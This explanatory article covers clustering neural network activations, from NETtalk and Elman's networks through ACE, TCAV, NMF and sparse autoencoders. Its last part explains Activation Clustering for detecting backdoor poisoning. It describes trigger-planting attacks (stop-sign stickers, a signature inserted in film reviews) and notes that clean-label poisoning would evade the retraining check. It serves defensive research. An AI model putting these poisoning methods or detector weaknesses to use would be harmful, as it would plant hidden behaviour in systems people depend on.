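# Clustering neural network activations to discover concepts and detect backdoors

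## What it means to cluster a network's activations

Clustering a neural network's activations is a way to study what the network has learned. A researcher feeds it many inputs, records the numbers it computes on the way to each answer, and uses an algorithm to group inputs with similar numbers. People then look at what the members of each group have in common. Cognitive scientists did this in the 1980s with networks of a few hundred units. Activation Clustering (2018) and Automated Concept-based Explanation, or ACE (2019), made it practical for deep networks. The first looks for training data that an attacker has tampered with, and the second sorts pieces of images into visual concepts such as stripes or wheels. Both assume that closeness among a network's internal numbers is meaningful. Researchers disagree about whether the groups give an overview of how the network processes its inputs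 or only divide up its internal numbers neatly.

### From an input to a point in space

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another in a series of steps called layers. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) writes the network as f = f(L) ∘ … ∘ f(1), so the output of layer 1 is the input of layer 2, and so on up to layer L.

*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, a small network that learned to pronounce English. It has three layers of units, each holding one number. The 203 input units represent a window of seven characters. Each position in the window has 29 units, one for each letter and three for punctuation and word boundaries, and only one of the 29 is on at a time. The 26 output units describe the sound of the middle letter. The 80 "hidden" units sit between the input and output layers. Each hidden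 unit multiplies every input number by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1. The network has 18,629 weights, which start out random. Training repeatedly compares the network's answer with the correct sound and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

When the window contains "a cat", with the c in the middle, the hidden layer produces a list of 80 numbers, called the layer's activation vector for that input. Moving the window along by one letter gives a different vector. Just as two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper and three locate a point in a room, these 80 numbers locate a point in an 80-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. The distance between two points is calculated as it is in two or three dimensions, by subtracting their coordinates, squaring the differences, adding the squares, and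 taking the square root. Some papers, including *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), call this space the latent space.

### Grouping the points

The most common algorithm for the sorting is k-means, where k is the number of groups, which the user chooses in advance. *Clustering*, a guide to the software library scikit-learn, describes three steps. The algorithm first picks k starting centroids, which in the simplest version are k of the points themselves. It then assigns every point to its nearest centroid. Finally, it moves each centroid to the average of the points assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until the centroids stop moving.

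Suppose a layer had a single unit, and six inputs produced the values 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 11. With k = 2 and starting centroids at 1 and 2, k-means runs like this:

| Round | Centroids | First group | Second group | New centroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2, 3, 9, 10, 11 | 1 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 and 7 | 1, 2, 3 | 9, 10, 11 | 2 and 10 |
| 3 | 2 and 10 | 1, 2, 3 | 9, 10, 11 | 2 and 10 |

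The values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 have no gap that separates them into groups. If k-means starts with centroids at 1 and 6, it returns the groups 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6, with centroids at 2 and 5. If it starts with centroids at 1 and 2, they move to 1.5 and 4.5 after two rounds. The value 3 is then equally far from both, so its group depends on how the software breaks ties. Because the starting points can change the result, people usually run k-means several times and keep the best one.

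"Best" here means the smallest sum of squared distances between the points and their centroids. K-means splits each list into two groups of three, and the sum is 4 both times, even though only the list with the gap contains two groups. Rousseeuw wrote in *Silhouettes* (1987), which introduced the standard remedy, that methods of this kind "always come up with k groups, whatever the data are like".

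The silhouette score measures how well a point fits its cluster. For any point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b). A score near 1 means the point is well inside its cluster, a score near 0 means it lies between two clusters, and a score near −1 means it probably belongs in the other one.

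- In the first list, the value 2 lies 1 away from both 1 and 3, so a = 1. Its distances to 9, 10 and 11 are 7, 8 and 9, so b = 8. The score is 7/8, or 0.875.
- In the second list, the value 3 lies 2 away from 1 and 1 away from 2, so a = 1.5. Its distances to 4, 5 and 6 are 1, 2 and 3, so b = 2. The score is 0.5/2, or 0.25.

Averaged over all six values, the scores are 0.83 and 0.51, but 0.51 would not alarm anyone who had not seen the data. Rousseeuw suggested choosing the k with the highest average. Because b requires a second cluster, this rule can never recommend k = 1, meaning no separate groups. For the evenly spaced list, it selects two groups (0.51) over three pairs (0.42). High averages can also mislead, since seven identical objects and one distant outlier average 0.88.

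K-means also tends to produce round, compact clusters. Distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows, so scikit-learn's documentation suggests first reducing the dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the points vary most.

HDBSCAN (Hierarchical Density-Based Spatial Clustering of Applications with Noise) looks for crowded regions separated by emptier ones. It lengthens the distances to points that have few close neighbours, links all the points into one network using the shortest connections, and then cuts the links from the longest down. A piece that stays large enough is a cluster, while a point that breaks off alone counts as noise and belongs to no cluster. If a stray value of 50 is added to the first list, k-means with k = 2 puts the 50 in one group and the other six values in the other. HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster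 size of three returns the clusters 1, 2, 3 and 9, 10, 11 and leaves the 50 out. Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN doesn't require the user to choose the number of clusters, though it has other settings to choose.

### The first cluster analyses

Sejnowski and Rosenberg used clustering to study how NETtalk had organised English spelling. They took a network that got 95% of the sounds right on a list of 1,000 common words and averaged its hidden activations for each pairing of a letter with a sound, which gave 79 vectors of 80 numbers. They then applied hierarchical clustering, which starts with each point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest two until all the points are joined in a tree. The tree separated vowels from consonants completely. It then divided the vowels by letter, but grouped the consonants more by sound. Two more networks, trained from different random starting weights,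 ended up with entirely different weights but nearly the same tree, which is good evidence that the grouping was not an accident of one training run. The result is weaker evidence that the networks discovered vowels, because they were trained to output a code that describes sounds by how the mouth makes them, including vowel height.

*Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) trained a network to predict the next word in a stream of two- and three-word sentences built from 29 words. Each word was a list of 31 digits, with a single 1 and the rest 0s, so all words were equally far apart. Nothing in the input or the target marked a word as a noun or a verb. The 150 hidden units received the current word and a copy of their own previous values, so earlier words could influence how the network processed later ones. After six passes through about 27,500 words, Elman froze the weights, recorded the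 hidden activations, averaged them for each word and clustered the 29 averages. The resulting tree split into verbs and nouns. The nouns split into animate and inanimate, the animate nouns into humans and animals, and the verbs by whether they take a direct object. *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) stressed that the network had developed these categories without being explicitly taught them.

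In a footnote to the 1990 paper, Elman credits Tony Plate with a reason for caution. The hidden activations depend heavily on the preceding words, and nouns tend to follow the same words as other nouns. Averaging a noun's activations over all its contexts will therefore give a result similar to the average for any other noun, even in a network that has learned nothing. Another of Elman's experiments is consistent with this concern. Elman replaced "man" everywhere with an invented word, "zog", and ran the new sentences through the frozen network. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. Since the network had never trained on "zog", its position can only have come from the words around it. The activations clearly carried information about word classes, but we can't tell from the averaged tree how much of it came from training. Plate's proposed check was to cluster the individual occurrences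 of each word instead of the averages.

### Backdoors and how to score a detector

In these early studies the researchers knew which categories they hoped to see. Security researchers use clustering for a more specific purpose, to detect backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned in training, that makes a model give an attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain trigger is present. For example, a road-sign classifier might work normally except that it reads any stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit. A poisoned example is a training example that the attacker has altered to plant such a rule. In this case, it would be a photograph of a stop sign with a yellow sticker added and the label changed to "speed limit". The US standards institute NIST (2025) publishes a taxonomy and glossary of the wider field, adversarial machine learning.

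Tests of detectors often use two measures, the true-positive rate and AUROC. The true-positive rate is the share of poisoned examples that a detector flags, so flagging 450 out of 500 gives 0.9. It doesn't measure how many clean examples are also flagged, so a detector that flags everything scores 1. AUROC avoids this problem because it compares the scores of poisoned and clean examples. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned example a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two poisoned examples score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the poisoned example scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

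A detector can do well on both measures even if nobody understands why the poisoned examples separate from the rest. That may be enough for catching poisoned examples, but it doesn't explain the network.

### Reproducing a network and explaining it

A chart listing which drink each button on a hot-drinks machine produces is a functional approximation of the machine. It reproduces the pairs of input and output, but even a flawless chart can be useless to a repairer because it doesn't show the mechanism that produces those pairs. A diagram of the pipes and valves that shows how pressing a button leads to a drink is a structural approximation, because it identifies that mechanism.

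Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a very similar distinction for neural networks. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps closely match the model's activations, layer by layer, on a given range of data. Producing the same outputs with a different algorithm is not enough for explanatory faithfulness.

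Suppose someone attaches gauges to the pipes of the drinks machine, presses every button, and groups the buttons that give similar readings. The milky drinks fall into one group. A cluster of activations is roughly one of these groups. Unlike the chart, it does not predict the drink, though one could build a crude predictor by always answering with the most common drink in the group. It also does not show which valve opened, as the diagram would, and the gauges may be on a pipe that does not affect the drink.

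Clustering compares activation vectors by distance, but the next layer of the network takes weighted sums of them. In *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud* (1994), Bullinaria found a problem with this in a descendant of NETtalk that had 300 hidden units and pronounced all 2,998 of its training words correctly. Clustering the averaged activations gave a sensible picture, with vowels beside vowels. Clustering individual words put "give" next to "gibe" and "pint" next to "tint", although the network correctly pronounced the vowels in each pair differently. The distinction was present in the activations, since the output layer used it, but overall distance obscured it because every unit contributes to that distance. Bullinaria got a more reliable view by projecting the activations onto the network's own output weights.

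It can also be unclear whether a cluster describes the network or the data. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes an explanation as a model of a model, because it approximates the network, which itself approximates some part of the world. A group of vowels could therefore reflect how NETtalk reads, or it could reflect a regularity of English that would show up in almost any system processing English text. The nearly identical trees from three networks are compatible with both. ACE avoids the question by defining a concept as a cluster and the concept's vector as the cluster's centre, according to Schwalbe's summary. Showing that the vowel cluster is part of a mechanism would require changing the activations that distinguish it and checking whether the pronunciation also changed. Neither NETtalk's tree nor Elman's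 came with such a test.

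## Turning image segments into concepts

Sejnowski and Rosenberg could average NETtalk's activations by letter and sound because every input came with both. A photograph of a police van has a single label, and nothing marks off the tyres, windows or lettering. Anyone who wants to know whether a classifier relies on the lettering must first find a way to pick it out.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The user supplies example pictures of a concept, perhaps 30 photographs of striped things, and TCAV tests whether stripes push a network towards the answer "zebra". It can only test concepts that somebody has already thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which keeps the same test but uses a clustering algorithm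 to supply the examples.

They thought a precise definition of "concept" too difficult, and listed three requirements instead:

- **Meaningfulness:** an example of the concept means something on its own, and different people see the same meaning in it. A patch of stripes can pass, while a single pixel may not.
- **Coherency:** the examples look like one another and unlike the examples of other concepts.
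- **Importance:** the network needs the concept to be present in order to recognise the class correctly.

### From photographs to clusters

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. They picked 100 classes at random and treated each one separately. The procedure for one class is:

1. Take 50 training photographs of the class.
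2. Cut up each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, using SLIC, a fast algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The three sizes are meant to capture whole objects, parts of objects, and textures.
3. Resize each segment to the input size of Inception-V3, padding it with a shade of grey that counts as zero for the network.
4. Run each segment through the network as if it were a photograph, and record the activation vector at a late layer called mixed_8.
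5. Group the vectors with k-means, with k = 25.
6. In each cluster, keep the 40 segments nearest the centroid and throw away the rest.
7. Drop clusters that come from too few photographs or have too few members.
8. Give each remaining cluster an importance score with TCAV.

Segmentation is meant to make the concepts meaningful, though SLIC sometimes returns a segment that shows nothing recognisable or several things at once. Steps 5 and 6 are meant to make the concepts coherent, and TCAV is used to measure their importance.

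The clustering step uses the network to group similar segments, instead of having a person sort them by eye. Ghorbani and colleagues relied on earlier research that found distance in the late layers of such networks to be a good measure of how similar two images look. They compared several layers and chose mixed_8 as a compromise, because earlier layers are better at matching textures and colours and later ones at matching objects. They also tried other clustering algorithms, one of which typically produced 30 to 70 clusters. They reported that k-means with the trimming in step 6 gave the best results, but did not say how they measured this.

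### How much the selection leaves out

Each photograph yields 15 + 50 + 80 = 145 segments, so 50 photographs yield nominally 7,250. After trimming, the 25 clusters hold at most 40 segments each, so at most 1,000 segments (about 14%) remain, and step 7 can only lower that number.

The size of the reduction depends on a detail that the paper leaves unclear. A cluster survives step 7 if its segments come from more than half of the photographs, if they come from more than a quarter and the cluster has more than 50 members, or if the cluster has more than 100 members. The paper describes the trimming first, but a cluster trimmed to 40 members could never meet either size threshold, so the thresholds only make sense if they refer to clusters before trimming. The average cluster has 290 members at that point, so it would easily pass on size alone.

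The trimming also makes clusters look more distinct than they are. Suppose the activations were the evenly spaced values 1 to 10. K-means with k = 2 can split them into 1 to 5 and 6 to 10, with centroids at 3 and 8. Keeping the three values nearest each centroid leaves 2, 3, 4 and 7, 8, 9, with a clear gap between them. The average silhouette score rises from 0.56 to 0.73, although the data never contained two groups. When ACE displays 40 similar wheels, we learn that the centre of the cluster is coherent, but not whether the other 250 or so segments were wheels too.

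Ghorbani and colleagues argue that outlying segments can be discarded because each is either meaningless or belongs to a concept too rare to form its own cluster. For example, we learn little about police vans from grass that appears in only one photograph of a van. The rule is sensible for finding what is typical of a class, but much less suitable for an overview of everything the network responds to. If a yellow sticker in one photograph out of fifty changed the network's output, ACE would probably discard it for the same reason as the grass.

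### The importance score

TCAV first finds a direction in activation space that represents the concept. It trains a linear classifier to separate the activation vectors of the concept's examples from those of random images. The concept's direction is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing to the concept's side. In ACE, the examples are the segments in a cluster. The unit vector differs from the cluster's centroid because it also depends on the activations of the random images.

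The next step is to ask what happens to the network's score for a class if an image's activation vector moves a tiny distance along the arrow. The rate of change is called the directional derivative:

S = ∇h(a) · v

Here a is the activation vector, v is the concept's direction, and h is the part of the network that turns the activation vector into a score for the class. The gradient ∇h(a) lists the rates at which the score changes as each number in a increases. Suppose a layer has two units and, for one photograph, the zebra score rises at a rate of 3 as the first number increases and falls at a rate of 1 as the second increases. If the direction for stripes is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1. Because S is positive, moving the activation vector slightly in the stripes direction would raise the zebra score.

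The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 zebra photographs out of 100, the score is 0.8.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, gives some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training many times, typically 500, with different random images for comparison. They accept the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

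The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's images for which the derivative is positive, regardless of its size. Suppose that across ten photographs of a class, concept A has a derivative of 0.01 every time, while concept B has a derivative of 5 eight times and −0.01 twice. A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.8, so A ranks higher even though B's typical effect is 500 times as large. Kim and colleagues noted that a measure could take size into account, but ACE used the standard score. A high rank in ACE therefore means that a concept helps consistently across images, though perhaps only slightly.

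TCAV also doesn't match the third requirement. Ghorbani and colleagues call a concept important if a correct prediction needs it, but TCAV measures whether slightly more of the concept would help the prediction. A network could respond positively to both the tyres and the lettering of a police van and still recognise the van without either. Ghorbani and colleagues tested importance separately by removing and adding concepts.

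### What ACE found

Many of the results matched common sense. For police vans, the lettering on the vehicle was important but the asphalt under it was not. ACE grouped two car windows together although one was twice the size of the other. For carousels, the lights mattered more than the seats.

The best-known result is that players' jerseys, not the ball, were the most important concept for basketball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 training photographs and found a jersey in 48 of them, so jerseys were a reliable clue. Researchers can learn about both the network and its training data from this result, and nobody had to suspect jerseys beforehand. But a jersey doesn't necessarily add more to the basketball score than a ball does, because TCAV counts only the signs of a concept's effects and ignores their size. ACE returns sets of image segments without names, and the researchers decided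 that one set showed "jerseys" and another "lava". They also ran experiments in which people judged whether the sets were coherent and meaningful.

Their paper lists several drawbacks of ACE. Some clusters were incoherent or meaningless, either because of errors in segmentation or clustering or because segments with similar activations didn't look similar to people. Such clusters were rare, and none ranked among the five most important concepts in any of the 100 classes. ACE had only been tried on images, and it can't find a concept that doesn't correspond to a group of pixels.

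ACE also returned apparent duplicates. In one class it found three kinds of ocean surface (wavy, calm and shiny), all with similarly high importance scores. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network represents them differently or whether they should form one "ocean" concept. The clustering can't show which is right, because k-means with k = 25 always returns 25 clusters and may have split one continuous range of ocean surfaces into three.

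In *ConceptExplainer*, Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) called ACE and TCAV the most widespread approaches to explaining networks with concepts. ACE handles one class at a time, so they added a second round of clustering to group similar concepts from different classes. This showed, for example, that white wolves and Samoyed dogs share a concept of white fur, which may help explain why a network confuses them.

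### From clusters to mixtures

A segment can show both a zebra's leg and the grass around it, but k-means must put it in a single cluster. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) objected that ACE's concept scores "can only be binary", and that ACE loses information by discarding some segments and ignoring how far each kept segment is from its centroid. Their method, ICE, uses non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) instead. NMF approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a small set of shared parts. Neither the parts nor the weights can be negative, so one part can't cancel out another.

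Suppose a layer has two units. K-means has found a "stripes" centroid at (10, 0) and a "grass" centroid at (0, 10), and NMF has found the same two vectors as parts. The two methods would describe five pieces of image like this:

| Piece of image | Activation vector | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra's flank | (10, 0) | stripes | 1 × stripes |
| Lawn | (0, 10) | grass | 1 × grass |
| Zebra's leg in short grass | (6, 4) | stripes | 0.6 × stripes + 0.4 × grass |
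| Zebra's leg in tall grass | (4, 6) | grass | 0.4 × stripes + 0.6 × grass |
| Zebra's flank in fog | (5, 0) | stripes | 0.5 × stripes |

K-means puts the two legs in different clusters although they differ only slightly, and it treats the leg in short grass as if it were pure flank. NMF represents each leg as a weighted sum of flank and grass. On real activations, the weighted sum would only approximate each vector.

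K-means and NMF can also differ in how they treat the foggy flank. With a larger k, k-means might give it its own cluster, because it lies some distance from the clear flank. Zhang and colleagues point out that clustering can produce similar concepts from groups that lie in the same direction but at different distances from zero. NMF can treat such groups as one part at two strengths. The ocean surfaces could be an example, but ACE's results don't show whether they are.

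ICE also doesn't use segments. The late layers of an image network keep a coarse grid of positions, each with its own activation vector, and ICE factorizes those vectors directly. It can then rebuild the activations from the parts and weights, pass them through the rest of the network, and check whether the prediction changes. Zhang and colleagues did this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with between 5 and 50 concepts each. Principal component analysis preserved the predictions best, NMF came close, and clustering preserved them least well.

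NMF's advantage was less clear in tests with people. In three set-ups, participants matched a highlighted part of an image to the right concept 74%, 63% and 81% of the time with NMF, and 66%, 45% and 79% of the time with clustering. Only the difference in the second set-up was statistically significant. The main argument for NMF over clustering is therefore that it keeps more information.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) developed the approach further in *CRAFT*. They worried that ACE's grey padding could bias the activations, since networks don't normally process images with grey surrounds. CRAFT instead uses rectangular crops, which many networks already process in training. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that express it most strongly and factorizes their activations again at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts.

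CRAFT also replaces TCAV with Sobol indices, which, unlike TCAV, account for the size of an effect. It multiplies each concept's weight by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs them through the rest of the network. It repeats this many times and works out how much of the variation in the output involves each concept, alone or in combination with others. In one example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". CRAFT traced the mistake mainly to two concepts, dirt and ski pants. People clearing snow often wear ski pants, and the network had probably never seen an astronaut's trousers. A method that put each image in one cluster could not have linked the mistake to both concepts.

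*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) treats K-means and NMF as two ways of solving A ≈ UVᵀ, where each row of A is an activation vector, each column of V is a concept, and U holds the weights. K-means requires each row of U to contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, while NMF requires only that U and V have no negative entries.

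The stricter rule of k-means has the advantage of making concepts more repeatable. Fel, Boutin and colleagues extracted concepts from different subsets of the same images and measured how much the concepts changed. On the network ResNet50, the instability score was 0.08 for k-means, 0.14 for NMF and 0.38 for principal component analysis. But k-means also had the highest error in rebuilding the activations, at 0.66, compared with 0.57 for NMF and 0.54 for principal component analysis.

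### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still developing NMF. For instance, *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) adds a term that keeps the rebuilt activations faithful to the network's predictions. Clustering is also still used, often alongside newer methods. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) uses k-means centroids as one of several ways to find concepts without labels. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, sample one activation vector from each of 50,000 images and find concepts in them by clustering or with a sparse autoencoder. Lambert, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Clustering for Explainability*, instead take a single image and group the network's 2,048 final activation maps by where in the image they are active, so their clusters contain parts of the network rather than pieces of images.

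Sparse autoencoders are now a common approach (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026, *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*). A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to approximate each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a list of thousands. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the use of too many directions. Like NMF, it allows an input to contain several concepts. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to an image encoder's activations, then uses a multimodal language model to name each direction from the images that express it most strongly.

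In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) compared the main methods on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. They divided each image into 256 patches and fitted every method to the patches' activations without labels. They checked the results against ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled the objects. In the table, purity is the share of a concept's 16 highest-scoring patches that show the matching object. Coverage is the share of object classes for which at least one concept was a reasonably good detector.

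| Method | Concepts used per patch | Rebuilding error | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 1 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Principal component analysis | 256 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Semi-NMF (allows negative values in the parts) | 256 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 379 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.26 |

K-means with 16,384 clusters had the highest purity but covered only about 3% of the classes, and its best cluster for "person" responded to roads. Clusters can therefore look convincing individually and still miss most of what the activations contain. ACE carries the same risk because it shows only the centre of each cluster. The sparse autoencoder covered about ten times as many classes as k-means but still missed roughly three-quarters of them.

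Squires and Ravikumar note that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can produce very different concepts. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes using sparse coding, an older, related method, to get more consistent concepts.

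## Flagging poisoned training examples, tested on planted poison

There is no list of the concepts Inception-V3 uses, so nobody can check whether ACE's clusters are correct. Backdoor detection allows a stricter test, because researchers can poison a dataset themselves, record which examples they altered, and count how many of them a clustering method finds.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced Activation Clustering for this task. The paper assumes an attacker who can add altered examples with false labels to the training data, but can't change the training process or the finished network. The defender has only the suspect data. Some earlier defences also needed 10,000 or more examples known to be clean, which are hard to get when the defender doesn't trust the data.

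A road-sign classifier with a backdoor labels both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as speed-limit signs. Chen and colleagues guessed that it recognises the first by the features of speed-limit signs and the second by the features of stop signs plus the sticker, and they expected this difference to show up in the activations.

### Splitting each class in two

The procedure has five steps:

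1. Train a network on the suspect data, poison included.
2. Run every training example through the network and record its activation vector at the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Separate the vectors by label, so that each class has its own set.
4. Shorten each vector to 10 numbers with independent component analysis (ICA), which describes the data by a few components that are as statistically independent of one another as possible.
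5. Run k-means with k = 2 on each class.

The defender has to train on the poisoned data because the separation depends on the network having learned the backdoor. Step 3 matters because a network that classifies digits will have ten large groups in its activations, one per digit, which would hide smaller splits. Within a single class, the split between poisoned and clean data is more likely to be the largest.

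Chen and colleagues chose the other settings by testing alternatives. ICA worked better than principal component analysis, with similar results for 6, 10 or 14 components. K-means was faster and more accurate than the three other clustering algorithms they tried. On handwritten digits, using only the last hidden layer detected poison better than combining several layers, perhaps because early layers mostly respond to simple features that have little to do with the poison.

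### Deciding whether a cluster is poison

K-means returns two clusters for a clean class as well, so the defender still needs a rule for deciding which clusters to throw out. Chen and colleagues proposed three:

- **Retraining:** Remove the cluster, train a new network on the remaining data, and use it to classify the removed examples. Let l be the number that the new network puts in the class they were labelled with, and p the number that it puts in the most common other class. If l/p is below a threshold, by default 1, the cluster counts as poison.
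- **Relative size:** A clean class tends to split into two clusters of similar size, while poison tends to form a small cluster of its own. A defender who believes that an attacker can't have poisoned more than 20% of a class can flag any cluster that holds less than 20% of it.
- **Silhouette score:** Two clusters should fit a poisoned class better than a clean one. If the class's average silhouette score is high, flag the smaller cluster. Chen and colleagues suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

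Suppose a cluster contains 100 images labelled "speed limit". A network trained without them classifies 90 as stop signs, 6 as speed limits and 4 as something else. Then l/p = 6/90, or about 0.07, so the cluster is probably poison, and the defender also learns that the images were really stop signs. If the new network had classified 90 as speed limits and 5 as stop signs, l/p would be 18 and the cluster would be treated as clean.

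Retraining requires training another network for each suspicious cluster. The size rule takes almost no computation, but the defender has to guess an upper limit on the amount of poison. The silhouette rule assumes that poison makes up less than half of the class, because it always flags the smaller cluster.

A person can also inspect the clusters directly. For images, Chen and colleagues made a mosaic of each cluster's members and an average of them. The mosaic for one cluster labelled "speed limit" plainly showed stop signs with a note stuck on them. For text, they listed each cluster's typical words.

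### The 2018 tests

The main test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues inverted a few pixels in the bottom right corner of some images and labelled each with the next digit up, so a 3 was labelled 4 and a 9 was labelled 0. With 10% of the data poisoned, Activation Clustering correctly classified 99.97% of the images as poisoned or clean. Results were nearly identical at 15% and 33%.

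They then ran the same clustering on the raw pixels, without the network, and accuracy fell to 58.6%. That is worse than flagging nothing, which would be right about 90% of the time when only 10% of the images are poison. A better measure here is the F1 score, which combines the share of poison that a detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct. It was 0.9996 for the activations and 0.16 for the pixels, so the network had made the poison much easier to separate.

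At 33% poison the gap was much smaller. Clustering the pixels gave an accuracy of 90.8% and an F1 score of 0.86. When a third of the images labelled "4" are really 3s with a mark in the corner, k-means can find most of them from the pixels alone.

Chen and colleagues added a picture of a sticky note to images of stop signs and labelled them as speed limits. Activation Clustering made no mistakes at 15% or 33% poison. At 10% or less, they couldn't get the network to learn the backdoor, so they couldn't test detection at those levels.

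They also poisoned a film-review classifier by adding the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelling them negative. With 10% of the negative class poisoned, the method again made no mistakes. The smaller cluster had 479 reviews, and its typical words included the signature, "good" and "fun", which are odd words for negative reviews. The larger cluster had 4,798, with words such as "bad" and "dull".

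A class with several natural subgroups could be harder, since k-means might separate the subgroups and leave the poison mixed in. To test this, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. They also poisoned the varied class of warning signs with both stop signs and speed limits. Accuracy was at least 99.9% in all five experiments of this kind.

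The proposed explanation is that a network must distinguish a 4 from a 7 to classify them correctly, but doesn't need to distinguish a 7 from an 8 if both have the same label. A plot of the activations supported this. The poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s lay near the clean ones, well away from the merged class, and the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less separate from one another. The explanation only covers poison that comes from another class and carries a false label.

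Finding the poison also let Chen and colleagues repair the network. They took a model trained with 33% poison, gave the poisoned digits their correct labels, and continued training. After 14 passes through these images, the error on a mix of poisoned and clean test images fell from 31–35%, depending on the digit, to 0–1.6%. Retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full data.

### Which rule held up

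Near-perfect separation of poisoned and clean examples helps a defender only if they can tell which classes are poisoned. Chen and colleagues therefore applied all three rules to poisoned and clean versions of ten classes. Poison made up 30% of the warning signs, about 10% of the negative reviews and 15% of every other class. Each table cell gives the value for the poisoned class, then for the clean one.

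| Class | l/p after retraining | Share in smaller cluster | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 0.01 / 15.18 | 15% / 47% | 0.21 / 0.08 |
| Digit 1 | 0 / 8.92 | 15% / 42% | 0.33 / 0.11 |
| Digit 2 | 0.01 / 8.35 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 |
| Digit 3 | 0.01 / 6.49 | 15% / 44% | 0.21 / 0.08 |
| Digit 4 | 0 / 15.47 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 |
| Digit 5 | 0 / 9.40 | 15% / 37% | 0.16 / 0.08 |
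| Digits 7, 8 and 9 merged | 0.01 / 23.74 | 15% / 30% | 0.15 / 0.11 |
| Speed-limit signs | 0.13 / 3.54 | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 |
| Warning signs | 0 / 5.83 | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 |
| Negative reviews | 0.01 / 315.5 | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 |

Retraining clearly worked best of the three methods, as Chen and colleagues also concluded. The ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones, so the default threshold of 1 gets all ten classes right.

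No silhouette score threshold identifies poison correctly for all ten classes, because the lowest poisoned score (0.09) is below the highest clean score (0.11). The warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison, although k-means had separated their poison almost perfectly. A threshold of 0.10 would raise false alarms for three clean classes and miss the poison in the warning signs. A threshold of 0.15 would raise no false alarms but miss the poison in the digit 2, the speed limits and the warning signs. Chen and colleagues suggested that a trusted clean dataset could supply a better threshold, reasoning that a class always scored higher with poison than without, but their own figures for the warning signs don't show this increase.

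The size rule performs somewhere in between. The largest poisoned cluster held 29% of its class, and two clean classes split 30/70. A limit between 29% and 30% would classify every cluster correctly, but a defender couldn't have known that in advance. With a limit of 35%, the defender would discard 30% of each of those two clean classes.

Retraining works because the poison has false labels, which a fresh network will correct. Some attackers alter only the images and keep the correct labels. A fresh network would then mostly agree with the labels, so l/p would be high and the cluster would pass as clean. These tests couldn't reveal this weakness.

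### Chest X-rays and CIFAR-10

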